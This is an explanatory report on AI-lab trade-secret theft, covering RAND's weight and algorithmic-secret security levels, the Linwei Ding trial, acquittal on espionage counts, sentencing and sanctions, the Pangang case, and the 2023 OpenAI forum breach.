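# AI trade-secret espionage cases and the push for state-grade security at AI labs

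## What counts as AI espionage, and what does it mean to securitize a lab?

AI espionage is the theft of secrets from companies that develop artificial intelligence. Strictly, the thief must work for a foreign state, but in everyday use the phrase covers almost any theft with a foreign connection, and sometimes theft with none. The usual targets are frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

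Since 2024, a handful of incidents, mainly the prosecution of the Google engineer Linwei Ding and a 2023 breach at OpenAI, have served as evidence that frontier labs need the kind of protection governments give to defence secrets, and that only a government can supply it. How well an incident supports this argument depends on what the thief took, how it got out, and who was going to receive it.

### What a lab has that is worth stealing

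The most obvious target is the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the file can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, focuses on weights because they are the product of all the data, computing power and methods used in training. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs but still has to pay to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). The thief also needs some knowledge of the model's architecture, but might be able to work that out from the weights. Once the model is stolen, the lab can't monitor or limit how the thief uses it.

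The large size of model weights helps the defender. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, and few employees need to read the whole file, so a lab can keep them on a small number of servers and watch for large transfers.

Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training models better or more cheaply, have no such protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the 2024 report, found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how hard it is to carry away. Methods range in length from a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code. The paper's example of a short one is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

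Stolen methods and stolen weights also differ in how useful they are to a thief. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A thief can apply a stolen method to successive generations of models, while stolen weights are a single model that will become outdated. But a thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to use a method can do little with it except sell it to a buyer who has them.

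AI trade secrets also include chip and data-centre designs. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and the systems that join thousands of them into one supercomputer. The Ding case concerns material of this kind. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) lists seven categories of trade secret, covering chips, machines, networking hardware and the software that runs them. None consists of model weights, so the recipient would still have to build the machine and train a model on it.

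### How it gets out

One route is through an insider, who has legitimate access and steals or leaks what they can reach. A foreign service can recruit an insider with bribes or threats, or plant one through the hiring process. An insider can also act alone, for money or to start a company. RAND consulted twenty experts about algorithmic secrets in 2025, and those at its workshop consistently ranked human intelligence (recruiting, planting and sounding out people) as the top threat, though the ranking reflects their concerns rather than a count of thefts.

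Outsiders can also hack in through a software flaw, a stolen password or a compromised supplier. RAND's 2024 report catalogued 38 ways to get at model weights, most of them familiar from other industries. It also warned that the public record understates the most advanced attacks, because many of the national security experts interviewed for it said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. The warning is reasonable, and if the worst cases stay secret, a thin public record is only weak evidence against the threat, though it still isn't evidence for it.

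Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Someone opens accounts, sends the original model many questions and trains a new model on the answers. The new model gains some of the original's ability without a spy, a break-in or a copy of the weights. RAND put distillation on its 2024 list, but the experts it consulted agreed mainly that they did not know how well AI-specific attacks of this sort would work.

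Some losses involve no spy. RAND's two examples of developers permanently losing control of a leading model, Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in January 2024, were both leaks.

### Two crimes, one difference

American law has no offence called AI espionage, so prosecutors rely on the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which created the crimes of theft of trade secrets and economic espionage. Both require a trade secret, which the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title defines by two conditions. The information must have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means, and the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A lab with little or no security may therefore have no trade secrets under the law, which is why the prosecutors in the Ding case described Google's guards,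 badge readers and network monitoring before describing what Ding did.

The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* section (§ 1831) and the one that follows it (§ 1832) describe the forbidden acts in almost identical words: stealing a secret, copying or sending it without authorization, or receiving it knowing it was stolen. The other parts of the two offences differ. Federal courts in California use model jury instructions from the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, and these break each crime into its elements. The table compares the Ninth Circuit's *23.15 Theft of Trade Secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832)* and *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, with the maximum sentences from the statute.

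| | Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) | Economic espionage (§ 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Any |
| State of mind about the benefit | Intent | Intent or knowledge |
| Harm to the owner | Defendant intended it or knew of it | Not an element |
| Link to commerce | Secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | Not an element |
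| The act | Knowingly stealing, copying or receiving the secret | The same |
| Maximum prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |

Economic espionage does not require three elements of trade-secret theft: the economic motive, the injury to the owner and the link to commerce. It requires a link to a foreign state instead. In an ordinary case against someone who has copied an employer's files, those three elements are seldom hard to prove, so the state link decides which crime the prosecution can prove.

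A foreign instrumentality can be a private-looking business, but only if a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates it. A foreign agent is an officer, employee, proxy or other representative of a foreign government. A start-up is neither merely because it is in Shanghai. But a thief who cares only about money still commits economic espionage if he knows that a ministry will benefit. In its comment, the Ninth Circuit reserves the espionage instruction for cases with evidence of "foreign government sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity" and leaves commercial cases to § 1832.

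Prosecutors charged Ding under both sections for the same seven categories of trade secrets, and a jury convicted him on all fourteen counts. Judge Vince Chhabria then threw out the seven espionage convictions for lack of proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

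Two other details of trade-secret law matter for AI. If the charge is attempt or conspiracy, the government need not prove that the information was a trade secret, only that the defendant reasonably believed it was. And the 2016 law that allowed private trade-secret suits in federal court excludes reverse engineering from the "improper means" of getting a secret. That makes it harder to call distillation theft, because distillation is arguably a form of reverse engineering.

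### Securitization

The law determines what a thief did, but not how a society should respond. In international relations, securitization (no relation to the financial practice) is the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its fullest statement in *Security* (1998). They belonged to what became known as the Copenhagen School, which extended the idea of security from military matters to political, societal, economic and environmental ones (Wertman and Kaunert, 2023).

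In securitization theory, an actor first declares that something threatens the survival of a thing people value, called the referent object. The actor then argues that the danger is too urgent for normal politics and asks for measures that the usual rules would not allow. The theory calls this a securitizing move, and the issue is securitized only if an audience accepts it.

In the case of a frontier lab, the actor might be an official, a researcher or the lab's own chief executive. The referent object might be a country's lead in AI, or the safety of the public if someone hostile obtained a dangerous model. Government vetting of researchers or restrictions on their travel would count as exceptional measures, but better passwords and a larger security team would not, since companies buy those anyway. The audience might be Congress, the White House, a lab's board or its staff.

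*Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel, 2007) lists three conditions that, according to the 1998 book, make a security claim more likely to be accepted. The claim should follow the familiar pattern of security talk, stressing survival and urgency, the speaker should hold a position of authority, and the alleged threat should have features that support the claim. A proven foreign spy inside an AI company would be such a feature, so a conviction for espionage rather than theft would make the claim more likely to be accepted, as well as affecting the length of the sentence.

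Calling an argument a securitizing move doesn't imply that the threat is real or that it isn't. Wæver borrowed from the philosopher J. L. Austin the idea that some utterances, such as promises, perform an action instead of describing something. Such utterances succeed or fail rather than being true or false, so whether a speaker persuades an audience is a separate question from whether the speaker is right about the danger.

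Stritzel's central criticism is that the theory puts too much weight on a speaker's words and too little on the social setting that gives them force. He also criticizes its account of the audience as vague. The theory does not say which audience matters when there are several, or how an observer can tell that one has been persuaded. This makes it hard to apply to AI labs, because Congress may do nothing while an agency acts, and a lab may agree about the threat but reject the remedy. The safest test is probably to look for changes in what people do or permit, such as a new law, budget or condition of employment. More warnings from the same speakers would not show that an audience had been persuaded. Even a real change is limited evidence, because a measure that follows a spy case may already have been under way.

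### RAND's five security levels

The protection that advocates ask for is state-grade security, meaning protection that could withstand a determined operation by a leading intelligence service. RAND's 2024 report supplied the scale on which people usually measure it. Each level takes its definition from the attacker it should stop:

- **SL1** can likely stop amateurs, roughly one person with a few days and up to $1,000.
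- **SL2** can likely stop most opportunistic professionals, roughly one capable hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000.
- **SL3** can likely stop criminal syndicates (ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million) and insiders.
- **SL4** can likely stop most standard operations by leading state agencies, roughly 100 specialists with a year and up to $10 million.
- **SL5** could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, roughly 1,000 specialists with several years and up to $1 billion.

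State-grade security corresponds to the top two levels of RAND's scale. RAND worded SL5 more cautiously than the other levels, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to work. The scale is based on the judgement of experts, including 32 whom RAND interviewed, rather than on trials against real attackers. It applies only to model weights. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a parallel scale for algorithmic secrets. They allow that a lab might sensibly aim for level 4 on one scale and level 2 on the other.

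### Main events

- **May 2022 to May 2023:** Ding uploads more than 1,000 confidential Google files to a personal account.
- **2023:** An intruder breaches OpenAI. The public learns of it in 2024.
- **December 2023:** Google detects further uploads by Ding, who resigns later that month.
- **January 2024:** The FBI searches Ding's home.
- **2024:** RAND publishes its five security levels.
- **4 February 2025:** A grand jury charges Ding with seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage.
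- **January 2026:** A jury convicts Ding on all fourteen counts.
- **July 2026:** RAND extends its framework to algorithmic secrets.
- **August 2026:** Judge Chhabria throws out the seven espionage convictions and leaves the seven theft convictions standing. By this time the White House has also accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

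## What did Linwei Ding take from Google, and what did the courts decide?

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national also known as Leon Ding, joined Google in May 2019 as a software engineer. He worked on the software for the company's supercomputing data centres, and part of his job was to make GPUs, the chips most AI companies use to train their models, run efficiently. The job gave him authorized access to confidential documents about the chips, the machines that hold them and the software that controls them.

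### From the first upload to the FBI search

On 21 May 2022, Ding began uploading Google's files to a personal cloud account. According to the Department of Justice's superseding indictment of February 2025, he copied material from Google's documents into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Google had software that monitored certain transfers out of its network, and prosecutors said that using Notes helped Ding evade immediate detection. He continued until 2 May 2023, by which time he had uploaded more than 1,000 files.

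About three weeks after the first upload, the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, an early-stage Chinese company, was emailing Ding about becoming its chief technology officer. The pay was 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and stock. Rongshu planned to make software that speeds up machine learning on GPUs, which was close to Ding's work at Google. Ding spent five months in China from late October 2022 and joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. In April 2023 its chief executive told potential investors that Ding was the chief technology officer, but Ding never told Google about his involvement with the company.

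By the end of May 2023 Ding also had his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to build a cluster management system, software that divides work among thousands of chips. He applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator, which accepted Zhisuan. On 20 November he signed an agreement giving a MiraclePlus affiliate seven per cent of the company in return for capital, and four days later he pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. Later that month he sent a Zhisuan chat group a document about Google's ten-thousand-chip computing platform, with the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

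Ding had asked a colleague to scan his badge at the office while he was travelling, so that he would seem to be at work. Security cameras recorded the colleague doing it on 4, 6 and 8 December 2023, when Ding was in China.

Google caught him after noticing a later, smaller upload, which he made to a second personal account on 2 December while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. On 8 December he signed an affidavit stating that he had deleted every copy of Google's non-public information in his possession. He did not mention the earlier thousand files or either company. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned.

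After Google learned of his pitch in Beijing, it searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads on or about 29 December, nineteen months after the first one. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight. A week later it searched his accounts and found the files there.

### What was in the files

Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets into seven categories:

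1. Specifications for the four main components of Google's TPU chip: the core that does most of the processing, a second core for sparse computation (calculations in which most of the numbers are zero), the link to memory, and the link through which chips exchange data.
2. Documents on the design, performance and operation of TPU chips, and of the machines and larger systems that Google builds from them.
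3. Design documents for the TPU software, which manages each chip, lets chips communicate and assigns groups of them to jobs.
4. Documents on the design, performance and operation of Google's GPU machines and systems. Google buys the GPUs but designs the machines around them.
5. Design documents for the corresponding GPU software.
6. Specifications for a chip component in Google's SmartNIC, a network card that takes over work from a server's main processor and moves data quickly.
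7. Design documents for the SmartNIC's networking software.

All seven concern the computer a company uses to train a model. The best-known case of AI espionage therefore involved neither model weights nor algorithmic secrets, the two assets that RAND's security scales are meant to protect. The secrets were still valuable. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), Google intended some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and to reduce its reliance on Nvidia. All three companies are American, and a leak to any of them could also have hurt Google.

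Published figures for the size of the theft differ because they count different things. At trial, the government put the total at 1,255 documents, or an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The government asked the jury to treat only 105 of those documents, about one in twelve, as trade secrets.

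### Theft first, espionage a year later

In March 2024 a grand jury indicted Ding on four counts of theft of trade secrets. Eleven months later it replaced them with seven theft counts, one for each category of trade secrets, and added seven counts of economic espionage over the same material, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's February 2025 press release, *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National In Relation To Alleged Plan*.

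To support the new charges, prosecutors pointed to three documents from late 2023:

- On 17 November Ding circulated a presentation, also meant for investors, that cited Chinese policies promoting a domestic AI industry.
- In December he drafted an application to a Shanghai talent programme, one of the state-sponsored schemes that pay researchers abroad to bring their knowledge to China. In it he wrote that his product "will help China to have computing power infrastructure capabilities" of international standard.
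- An internal Zhisuan memo of 14 December listed government agencies and universities among the company's intended customers.

The presentation is weak evidence by itself, since founders in many countries quote government policy to investors. The talent application and the memo are stronger evidence because they describe a benefit to China or a sale to state-controlled bodies.

Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft and that he had never disclosed the secrets to one. The Ninth Circuit's comment on its model jury instruction gave the sponsorship argument some support, because it reserves the charge for state-sponsored or state-coordinated theft.

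Chhabria rejected both arguments in June 2025, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). He wrote that the word "espionage" in the title of § 1831 did not add a requirement missing from its text. Under the section, it was enough that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign state, even if no government took part and the thief handed nothing over. The benefit could be reputational, strategic or tactical as well as economic.

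Chhabria ruled against Ding on the law, but in the same ruling he questioned part of the prosecutors' factual case. He let the charges proceed because of the memo, which suggested that Zhisuan meant to provide services directly to public bodies. He was much less convinced that Ding had wanted to advance China's national AI goals. He wrote that it "seems dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state, and not just himself through an opportunity the state offered. In April, he had already told the lawyers that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case had it involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

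### The trial

When the trial opened on 12 January 2026, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents he had copied were not trade secrets, and that Google and the prosecutors were trying to treat violations of the company's employee rules as crimes. His lawyer Lora Krsulich told the jury that being a bad employee "is not a crime," according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

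In closing arguments on 28 January, her colleague Grant Fondo focused on how loosely Google had guarded the files. He told the jury that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents, that some had no confidentiality notice, and that some of the information was already public in patents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the indictment, in which prosecutors wrote that Google restricted the secrets to employees whose duties related to them. If Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect the information, it was not a trade secret and all fourteen counts would fail. The jury evidently thought Google had done enough, which suggests that "reasonable measures" is a fairly low standard, and that a company can meet it with precautions that would do little against a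 spy on the staff.

Fondo's other main argument was that Ding never used the documents, transferred them or tried to sell them, and that the jury could convict him only by speculating about plans he never carried out.

Prosecutor Molly Priedeman replied that the timing of Ding's uploads showed their purpose. When potential investors in China asked for more technical detail, Ding uploaded more Google documents. He had told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by replicating Google's technology, and the government's experts had testified that the documents would let him "skip huge parts of the design process", which had taken Google more than ten years. Her argument addressed Ding's purpose rather than whether he had delivered the documents to anyone. That was enough for the theft counts, since § 1832 punishes copying a secret with the required intent even if no one later uses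 it.

But it does not refute Fondo's factual claim. The FBI found the files in Ding's own account, and neither the indictment nor Priedeman's argument, as Bloomberg Government reported it, identified anyone who received them from him. The Next Web wrote after the acquittal that "the material is still gone". The evidence doesn't establish that, although nobody can rule out a copy that investigators never found.

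The jury began deliberating that afternoon and convicted Ding on all fourteen counts the next day, after an 11-day trial. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, published on 30 January, the FBI's Roman Rozhavsky called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges and said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". Prosecutors had to prove only that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state or knew that he would, not that he had acted on its behalf. Chhabria let Ding stay out of custody until sentencing because he did not consider him a flight risk.

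### Why the espionage convictions fell

In February 2026, Ding's lawyers asked Judge Chhabria to acquit him on every count or order a new trial. The judge dealt with the theft and espionage counts separately. He also rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, Law360 reported.

On 29 June the judge upheld the theft convictions. In an order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), he wrote that the government had offered "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files. Zhisuan did not yet exist when the uploads began, but the judge accepted that Ding and a business partner in China were forming it.

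For the espionage counts, the same evidence pointed to a private start-up as the beneficiary, not the Chinese state. Prosecutors also had to show that Ding had the state's benefit in mind when he committed the theft. The indictment dated every espionage count between 1 June 2022 and 17 April 2023, but the evidence about China's government came from September to December 2023, at least four months after that period ended.

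At a hearing in June, Chhabria had asked the prosecutors how they could close this gap. One of them, Casey Boome, argued that a reasonable jury could infer that Ding had planned to work with Chinese state bodies from the start, "even as far back as May 2022", because he eventually carried out that plan. Inferring earlier intent from later conduct is normal, and the jury had apparently done so, but Chhabria called it a "real stretch" here. He found it very hard to infer from what Ding did in September or October that he had the intent in April.

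Priedeman argued that the uploads and a later download were different means of committing one continuing offence. In December 2023 Ding had downloaded the stolen files from his cloud account to his personal laptop. The Justice Department dates this to less than two weeks before he resigned, so he downloaded the files after signing an affidavit saying that he had deleted everything. Priedeman's argument would mean that the theft was still going on when Ding was courting public bodies. Chhabria replied that the theft was complete in April, and that the prosecutors could not rely on the download after the verdict because they had never told the jury that it was itself a theft. Fondo agreed, and said that they could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

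Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on 20 August. He called the case a "rare criminal trial" in which the government had won a conviction without sufficient evidence of one element of the crime (Miller, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*).

Chhabria also found the later evidence weak, so Fondo's "few sentences" seems optimistic. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as writing that nothing at trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in the government. In his view, by late 2023 Ding had only developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

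That remark is in some tension with the June 2025 ruling, in which Chhabria accepted that a plan to provide services to public bodies could support an espionage charge. A state university that buys a better computing system benefits even if the seller cares only about the money. The two rulings are compatible, because the intention Ding formed in September came too late to accompany a theft he had finished in April. But it remains unclear whether the same sales plan would have been enough if he had formed it in 2022.

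Ding's incompetence may have helped him too. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, Chhabria's ruling included the phrase "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, defence lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) conclude that timing, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can undermine proof that he intended to benefit a foreign government. This seems right for a case built on inference, because it is harder to believe that a man who improvises from one job offer to the next had his eventual customers in mind from the start.

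The acquittal establishes only that the prosecution's evidence was insufficient. It leaves open whether Ding would have shared the designs with the state and whether any Chinese official would have wanted them.

### A harder failure: the Pangang case

Five weeks before the acquittal, prosecutors from the same US Attorney's office dropped a case that appeared to have a much stronger link to the Chinese state. The defendants were Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned enterprise, and three subsidiaries. *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, describes the case as the first Economic Espionage Act prosecution of a company owned by the Chinese government.

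The secret was DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. Prosecutors alleged that Chinese officials had made the process a development priority in the early 1990s and enlisted Walter Liew, an engineer in California, to obtain it. Between 1998 and 2011, Liew signed contracts worth roughly $28 million with the Pangang companies, according to the indictment, and supplied them with technology he had obtained from DuPont employees.

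In its case against the companies, the government had most of what it lacked against Ding, including a state-owned buyer and contracts made during the alleged thefts. It still took fourteen years to bring the companies to trial. The court threw out attempts to serve a summons on several of them because delivering the papers to an affiliate in the United States did not satisfy the rules at the time. The companies then claimed the immunity of a foreign state, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against them in 2021 and 2025. The trial began on 7 July 2026. Six days later the government dismissed the charges with prejudice, so it cannot bring them again.

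Prosecutors gave no reason for the dismissal, so it doesn't prove that they could not have met § 1831's standard. Sidley's lawyers point to the difficulty of proving decades-old, cross-border conduct, which would be a problem under any statute. The same investigation had already led to Liew's conviction by a jury in 2014, and he received 15 years in prison for economic espionage.

Liew's conviction is probably a better guide to what prosecutors must prove under § 1831 than the collapse of the case against the companies. Prosecutors can prove the crime when they catch a thief who had a paying state customer at the time of the theft. Ding had no such customer. The Pangang companies allegedly were the customer, but they were in China, where an American court could hardly reach them. Prosecutors would face both problems if a real intelligence service stole from an AI lab, because the service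 would hide its link to the thief and its officers would stay at home. The scarcity of espionage convictions is therefore weak evidence of how often states steal from AI companies.

### The sentence

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The prison term was far below the ten-year maximum for a single theft count. The fine could have reached $250,000 for each theft count, and $5 million for each espionage count if those convictions had survived.

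Ding's sentence is much shorter than that of Chenguang Gong, an engineer who pleaded guilty in 2025 to one count of theft of trade secrets and received 46 months, nearly four times as long. Gong had copied more than 3,600 files from a research company in the Los Angeles area, including designs for sensors that detect missile launches. His case did not involve AI, but what he took had an obvious military use. Ding took designs for commercial data centres, and linking them to defence would have required several further steps.

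Other sentences for technology theft have been lighter than Ding's. An Israeli citizen who pleaded guilty in Arizona to conspiring to steal semiconductor designs was sentenced to time served, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*. The comparison has limited value because judges have wide discretion, and the three defendants differed in what they took and whether they admitted it. Ding's sentence does show a gap between the judge's view of what his crime deserved and the public description of it in January, when officials said he had put American technological leadership at risk.

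### Sanctions without a link to the state

Seven weeks after the sentencing, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Ding under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law on 5 January 2023. The Act requires sanctions on foreign persons whom the president identifies as having engaged in significant theft of Americans' trade secrets. As the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *Are US Intellectual Property–Based Sanctions Imminent?* (2024), the theft must be reasonably likely to cause, or have materially contributed to, a serious threat to American security, diplomacy or economic stability.

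The government left the law unused for three years. In February 2026, it sanctioned the first targets, the Russian national Sergey Zelenyuk and two companies, for brokering trade secrets stolen from an American company, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

The threshold is high, but it differs from the one in § 1831. Officials must judge how serious a theft's consequences are. They do not have to determine whether the thief meant to help a government, or persuade a jury. Chhabria's acquittal therefore did not legally prevent sanctions.

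IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026), citing the State Department's statement, reports that Zhisuan was on the list for having engaged in or benefited from the theft, and MiraclePlus for having given financial or other support connected with it. The other three entities were two MiraclePlus investment funds and a company that one of the funds owns. By IANS's account, the department cited the jury's verdict on the seven theft counts and mentioned neither the seven espionage verdicts nor the judge's decision to throw them out, which rejected the alleged link to China's government. However, the department did not repeat that allegation. It described the theft as benefiting Ding and Chinese technology companies, which the surviving convictions support.

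The department said that the theft from which Zhisuan benefited "occurred on or after January 5, 2023", the day the Act became law, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding had been uploading files for more than seven months by then, so the department relied on roughly the last four months of uploads. In November 2023, after the uploads in the indictment's theft counts had ended, MiraclePlus agreed to invest. Rongshu, which was recruiting Ding while he was copying files, is not among the five sanctioned firms.

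The sanctions block any property the entities have in the United States and prohibit all transactions with them except imports of goods, according to the Treasury listing for one of the MiraclePlus funds, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026). The listing also restricts loans from American banks. Businesses have until 19 January 2027 to complete certain transactions needed to wind down their dealings, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026). Four of the five targets are MiraclePlus and its affiliates, so much of the burden will fall on an investor in start-ups rather than on the company Ding founded.

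China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" the next day and promised "necessary measures" without naming any. It said China's progress in AI came from its own long-term research and had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

### Two appeals

By October 2026, the Justice Department was appealing the loss of the espionage convictions, ABC News reported, and Ding was appealing the theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

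The government may have a better chance on appeal than The Next Web suggested when it called the standard demanding. The Next Web's reason was that Chhabria had found that no reasonable jury could have convicted on the evidence. But an appeals court decides for itself whether the evidence was sufficient, and it must view that evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution. If the Ninth Circuit thinks a rational jury could have made the inference Boome asked for, from Ding's conduct in late 2023 to his plans in 2022, it can restore the verdict without a new trial. Ding would then be guilty of economic espionage again and would face a new sentence.

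## What was stolen from OpenAI in 2023, and why did the public learn of it only in 2024?

The public knows far less about the breach at OpenAI than about Ding's theft from Google, which led to an indictment, a trial and several rulings. What is known about the breach comes mostly from one newspaper article, which relied on two unnamed people, and a few sentences from the company.

The New York Times published the article on 4 July 2024, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran the same text as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). According to the two people, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. Executives told staff at an all-hands meeting in April 2023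 and also informed the board of directors. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

### What the hacker got

OpenAI has confirmed part of this account. It said that it told its board and employees in 2023 and "identified and fixed the underlying issue", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*. It also said that the hacker was a private individual without government affiliation and that the breach did not affect any source code repositories, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's latest reputation problem* (2024). The claims that the hacker took design details and that OpenAI never called the FBI rest on the Times's two sources, though OpenAI did not dispute either claim in those statements.

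The hacker probably stole a mix of algorithmic secrets and ordinary office talk. Nothing in the account suggests that the hacker copied a model. Being shut out of the systems that hold model weights would have kept the hacker from stealing them, but it would have protected algorithmic secrets less well. Some valuable methods fit in a few sentences, as RAND later found, and engineers discussing a new technique on a forum might well write those sentences down. They might also mention which experiments had failed, which would save a competitor from repeating them.

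In the past, OpenAI kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, and on Slack, a workplace messaging service, according to five people familiar with its practices cited in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The Times did not name the messaging system that the hacker entered, so it is unclear whether the hacker could have reached any of this documentation.

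The same five people said that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, and that anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that the repository does not contain all its code or any model weights, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. Even so, a hacker who reached the main repository could have learned much more than one who read a forum. How serious the breach was therefore depends largely on whether it affected any repositories, and OpenAI is the only source for the statement that it did not.

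OpenAI has not named the hacker, explained how it concluded that the person was acting alone, or described the flaw it fixed. The published accounts also do not establish how long the hacker had access, which technologies the stolen discussions covered, or whether anyone else received them.

### Why OpenAI kept it quiet

According to the Times's sources, the executives did not tell the public for two reasons. The hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners, and the executives saw no danger to national security because they thought the hacker was a private individual with "no known ties" to any foreign state.

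The first reason makes sense if the purpose of announcing a breach is to warn people whose data was stolen. The stolen secrets were OpenAI's own, and outsiders would have learned from an announcement mainly that the company's defences had failed.

The second reason is weaker. "No known ties" means only that OpenAI had found none, and a company is poorly placed to detect a link that a foreign intelligence service would try to hide. The FBI is better able to check, and OpenAI could have called it without telling the public. Even a hacker acting alone could have sold the material to a government afterwards.

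In the executives' defence, the stakes looked lower then. Even in July 2024, the Times found little evidence that existing AI systems were a significant national security risk. It quoted Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, as saying that society would probably not be hugely harmed if someone else had her company's latest technology. This is a reasonable argument against treating the breach as a national emergency, but it does less to justify not reporting a break-in to the police.

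The article's headline mentioned China, but the article did not implicate China in the breach. The connection came from employees' fear that a foreign adversary could do the same, and from a separate case in which Chinese hackers had used Microsoft's systems to attack federal government networks. If OpenAI is right about the hacker, the breach was not economic espionage. It might not even qualify as theft of trade secrets, which requires an intent to benefit someone economically, and nobody has said publicly what the hacker wanted. The breach is not evidence of hacking by a state, but it is good evidence that an outsider could get into OpenAI's internal discussions in early 2023.

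### The memo and the dismissal

Much of the breach's later influence came through Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI for about a year. He was on the superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in July 2023 to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. He left in April 2024 and two months later published a long essay arguing that the government would have to help protect AI secrets.

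Both sides agree that he had raised concerns about OpenAI's security and that OpenAI dismissed him, but they dispute whether those concerns had anything to do with his dismissal.

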